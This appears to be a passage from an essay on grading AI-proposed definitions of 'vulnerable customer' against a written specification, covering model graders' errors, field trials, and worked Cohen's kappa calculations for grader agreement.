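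Language models could serve as extra graders. When Cooper and colleagues had models rank critiques of the same text, GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080 compared with 0.173 for random guessing. But models can be confidently wrong about simple cases. One text was a purported derivation of an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A model can usefully flag verdicts for people to reconsider, but the system that proposed a definition should not help to grade it.

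Proposals that pass go to a trial. A bad definition could lead to someone's death, so at first staff should protect every customer covered by either the new definition or the present rule, and record which customers the new one would have missed. If the new definition does well, some call centres can adopt it while others keep the present rule, and researchers can compare what happens to their customers. The researchers' observations may overturn the graders' verdict.

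People can reopen the specification afterwards, but only for a reason they state in writing. Good reasons include discovering a need that nobody had listed, or finding that graders read a phrase in two ways. The failure of a favourite proposal is not a good reason. Sometimes a proposal will reveal a need, for instance by covering a healthy customer who keeps a neighbour's insulin in her fridge. The regulator can then add that need, but the graders must assess every proposal again, including the present rule.

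### Measuring whether a specification is specific enough

A specification may be too vague if two careful people who apply it often reach different verdicts. The regulator can check for this by comparing their grades. Suppose an AI system has proposed 50 definitions. Two people grade them knowing only that the concept should "help suppliers to treat vulnerable customers fairly", and another two grade them using the full specification.

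| | Vague function | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass it | 20 | 24 |
| Both graders fail it | 15 | 20 |
| Only the first grader passes it | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 2 |
| Agreement | 70% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | about 0.76 |

Percentage agreement alone can mislead. If two graders each passed nine in ten proposals at random, they would agree about 82 per cent of the time. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

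With the vague function, the first grader passes 30 of the 50 proposals, or 60 per cent, and the second passes 25, or 50 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the proposals and both fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. They would therefore agree on 50 per cent by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

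kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

With the full specification, one grader passes 56 per cent of the concepts and the other passes 52 per cent, so they would agree on about 50.2 per cent by chance. They actually agree on 88 per cent, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.76.

For comparison, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of Drucker and Mahowald's human judges. With only 50 proposals, the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent range is about 0.15 to 0.65 for the vague function and about 0.58 to 0.94 for the full specification.

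The regulator should read the six remaining disagreements one by one. If the graders understood a phrase differently, she can rewrite it. If they made different predictions about what staff would do, she needs a trial. If they disagreed about how much questioning a sick customer should have to put up with, whoever wrote the specification should have made that value judgement instead of leaving it to the graders.

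High agreement among graders does not show that the specification states the right function. If the specification had required only that staff could apply a definition from the account records in under a minute, the graders would probably have agreed about nearly all 50 proposals, and they would have passed the one that leaves out the man of ninety.

Graders can also agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) describes how a model could label texts as moral appeals to authority just because they contain words associated with authority. The model would agree with human coders whenever a text appraised someone in authority, but it would mislabel a text that only mentioned a president amid outrage about something else. To guard against this, the regulator can include some well-written definitions that plainly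 fail to meet the need and some clumsy ones that meet it. If both graders pass the well-written ones and fail the clumsy ones, they agree because they are both judging style.

### Is function too contestable to grade by?

A sceptic may say that the full specification raises agreement only because it leaves graders no room to disagree. Suppliers may want the law to protect only people whose lives are in danger, while charities may want it to protect any family with a baby from a cold winter. Each side could write a specification that its own graders applied consistently, and the two groups could still reach opposite verdicts. Whoever writes the specification gains power over everyone else. If Riggs is right that talk of a concept's function just directs attention to what matters in an inquiry, a kappa of 0.76 may also make one side's priorities look like a scientific measurement.

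This is a serious objection to letting one side write the specification and publishing only the grades. It is much weaker if the regulator publishes the specification with the grades. Suppliers and charities would disagree about the definitions anyway, and a vague function would only hide their reasons. If each side writes its own specification, graders can assess all 50 proposals against both. Suppose 24 proposals meet the charities' specification, 18 meet the suppliers', and 12 meet both. The regulator can set aside the 20 that meet neither. The two sides disagree about only 18 of the 50, and anyone can see which lines of the specifications cause the disagreement.

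Cooper and colleagues think that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions on philosophical questions. If so, the two sides may make more progress by arguing about whether a cold winter is bad enough for a baby to justify protecting the family than about what "vulnerable" should mean.

Writing specifications won't always narrow a dispute much. With a concept such as liberty, people may want such different things that no proposal meets everyone's specification and almost every proposal meets someone's. The grades would then show little more than who wants what. But when an AI system has proposed the concepts, even this record is useful, because it lets people check that the system did not choose the standard its own proposals passed.
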